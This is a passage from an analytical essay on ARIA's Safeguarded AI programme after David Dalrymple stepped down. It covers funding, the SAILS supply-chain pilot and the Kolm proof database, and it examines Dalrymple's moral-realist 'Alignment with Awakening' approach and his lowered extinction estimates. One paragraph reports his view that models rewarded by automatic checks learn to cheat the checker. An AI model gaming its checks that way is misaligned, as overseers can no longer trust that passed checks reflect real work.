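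Ammann's May thesis reduces the three areas to two, tooling and applications. It reports that the tooling was fully funded, but some of the money for applications had not yet been allocated. Ammann expects the most important uses to come from other people after the programme ends. The thesis therefore raises two open questions, how to maintain the free tools and whether to hold another call for applications in 2027.

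By late 2026, Ammann's programme was accepting cybersecurity proposals continuously and reviewing them every quarter. Teams build security software with machine-checked proofs in eight-week cycles, and a separate partner then tries to break it. This tests the programme's methods much faster than the original plan for power grids and drug trials would have. ARIA expects to fund only a few projects this way and may fund none in some quarters.

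ARIA has also renamed the programme's research area from "Mathematics for Safe AI" to "Trust Everything, Everywhere". The programme now aims to make software and infrastructure trustworthy whether the main threat comes from criminals or a rogue AI.

### What the pilots and the theory produced

SAILS, the pilot that ARIA features most prominently, is a project on pharmaceutical supply chains led by two executives of the start-up HASH. The team interviewed more than 80 people who work in those supply chains, built a library and mathematical models of the processes, and identified the most promising uses for Safeguarded AI. It is now working with companies to build and test products.

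This is useful groundwork, particularly because a world model of a supply chain has to include details that only the people who run it know. But it doesn't yet test Dalrymple's main claim. A test would require an AI to make real decisions about deliveries under a proved limit on the risk of, say, a hospital running out of a drug. The first phase of the machine-learning area produced even less that others could use, because its teams were preparing bids for an award that ARIA then cancelled.

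Most of the programme's results so far are theoretical. Dalrymple said in the 2026 interview that in September researchers would publish a work of several hundred pages on how to combine different kinds of mathematical model. Programmers had also started work on Kolm, a database that checks proofs piece by piece while many AI systems work on them together. It is meant to exchange results with Lean, the most popular proof checker.

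This is roughly on schedule by Dalrymple's original estimate of five to ten years, which many people in 2022 considered absurdly optimistic. Connor Leahy, who runs the AI company Conjecture, had estimated 30 to 60 years. But Dalrymple now believes that the original strategy would have required the tools to be finished already, which would make the programme too late for its original purpose even if it stays on schedule.

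### Dalrymple's return to moral philosophy

In April 2026 Dalrymple announced a new approach called "Alignment with Awakening". It relies on moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. He hopes that a wise enough AI will recognise these truths and act on them. According to his CV, his first subject at the institute had also been how to align AI with moral truth, "in case that exists", before he turned to safety engineering.

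According to the interview's notes, he thinks this could work because models that learn from human writing start out slightly good, and training them to judge their own answers against written principles makes them better. He thinks rewarding them for passing automatic checks can make them worse, because they learn to cheat the checker, so he wants AI companies to stop doing it.

That advice may conflict with his hope in November 2025 that AI companies would train their models with ARIA's proof-checking toolkit. The two positions may be compatible, since a proof checker is hard to cheat. But if automatic rewards damage a model's character even when it can't cheat, training with the toolkit could contribute to the problem he now worries about most.

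Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that in January 2026 he lowered his estimate of the probability that AI would cause human extinction from 40–50 per cent to 5–8 per cent, even if alignment research made no further progress. By the time of the interview, he put the risk at under 5 per cent, which included a military first strike with an untested weapon, the catastrophic misuse of biology, and the possibility that he was wrong about AI becoming wise.

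To justify a fall from 45 to 6.5 per cent, what Dalrymple observed would have to be about 12 times as likely if AI is going to turn out well as if it isn't. His main evidence is that recent models gave wise answers to his questions. But a model that had only learned to imitate wise people would give much the same answers, so the conversations should hardly change anyone's estimate. The same objection appears in the introduction to the interview, which Labenz had the AI model Fable 5 write. Dalrymple encourages other people to try the conversations themselves.

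The low figure also depends on what he counts as doom. According to the notes, he considers it certain that biological humans will gradually lose power to AI, and doesn't think this has to be bad. His 5 per cent is therefore not an estimate of the chance that humans permanently lose control, which some people would consider a catastrophe.

Other researchers told Transformer that the hardest part was still to come. Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, said people were still working "on easy mode" because models weren't really superhuman yet. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research expects many current methods to fail once they are. The programme hasn't adopted its founder's optimism either. Ammann writes in the thesis that how much AI can help with formal proofs still depends on how reliable and aligned the models are, and asks whether anyone should assume they will remain steerable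 until 2030.

### Whether such ideas need a champion

Safeguarded AI got a new thesis and new funding calls after Dalrymple stepped down, so an unusual idea does not always depend on one determined person to promote it, though these careers might suggest that it does. But the programme was well placed to continue, because its new director already knew the work, its founder stayed on to advise, and most of its money was committed. It will face a harder test after 2027, when someone has to maintain the tools without ARIA's budget.

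The programme also changed most while Dalrymple was still in charge. He abandoned the plan that had justified it, stopping the machine-learning phase and giving up on the international agreement that was supposed to make gatekeepers standard. His successor inherited the mathematical work and a shift towards cybersecurity that Dalrymple had already proposed.

Drexler has no deputy or budget for this line of thought, and much of it would probably stop developing if he stopped writing. Yet it has already spread further than his readership suggests, because Dalrymple built on his idea of an open agency. Cotton-Barratt recommends this kind of reinvention. The drawback is that ARIA's programme tests proofs rather than competing planners and critics, so its results would reveal only a little about whether Drexler's version works.

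Two cases can't show whether money made the difference. Safeguarded AI also had staff, a successor and a product that engineers could divide into contracts, and any of these might explain why it survived a change of leader. The institute closed despite having a large grant it couldn't fully spend. Choosing these two cases also introduces bias, because each idea had somebody who kept working on it. Ideas from the institute that found neither a funder nor a persistent author would be the best evidence for the claim, but they are much harder to find.
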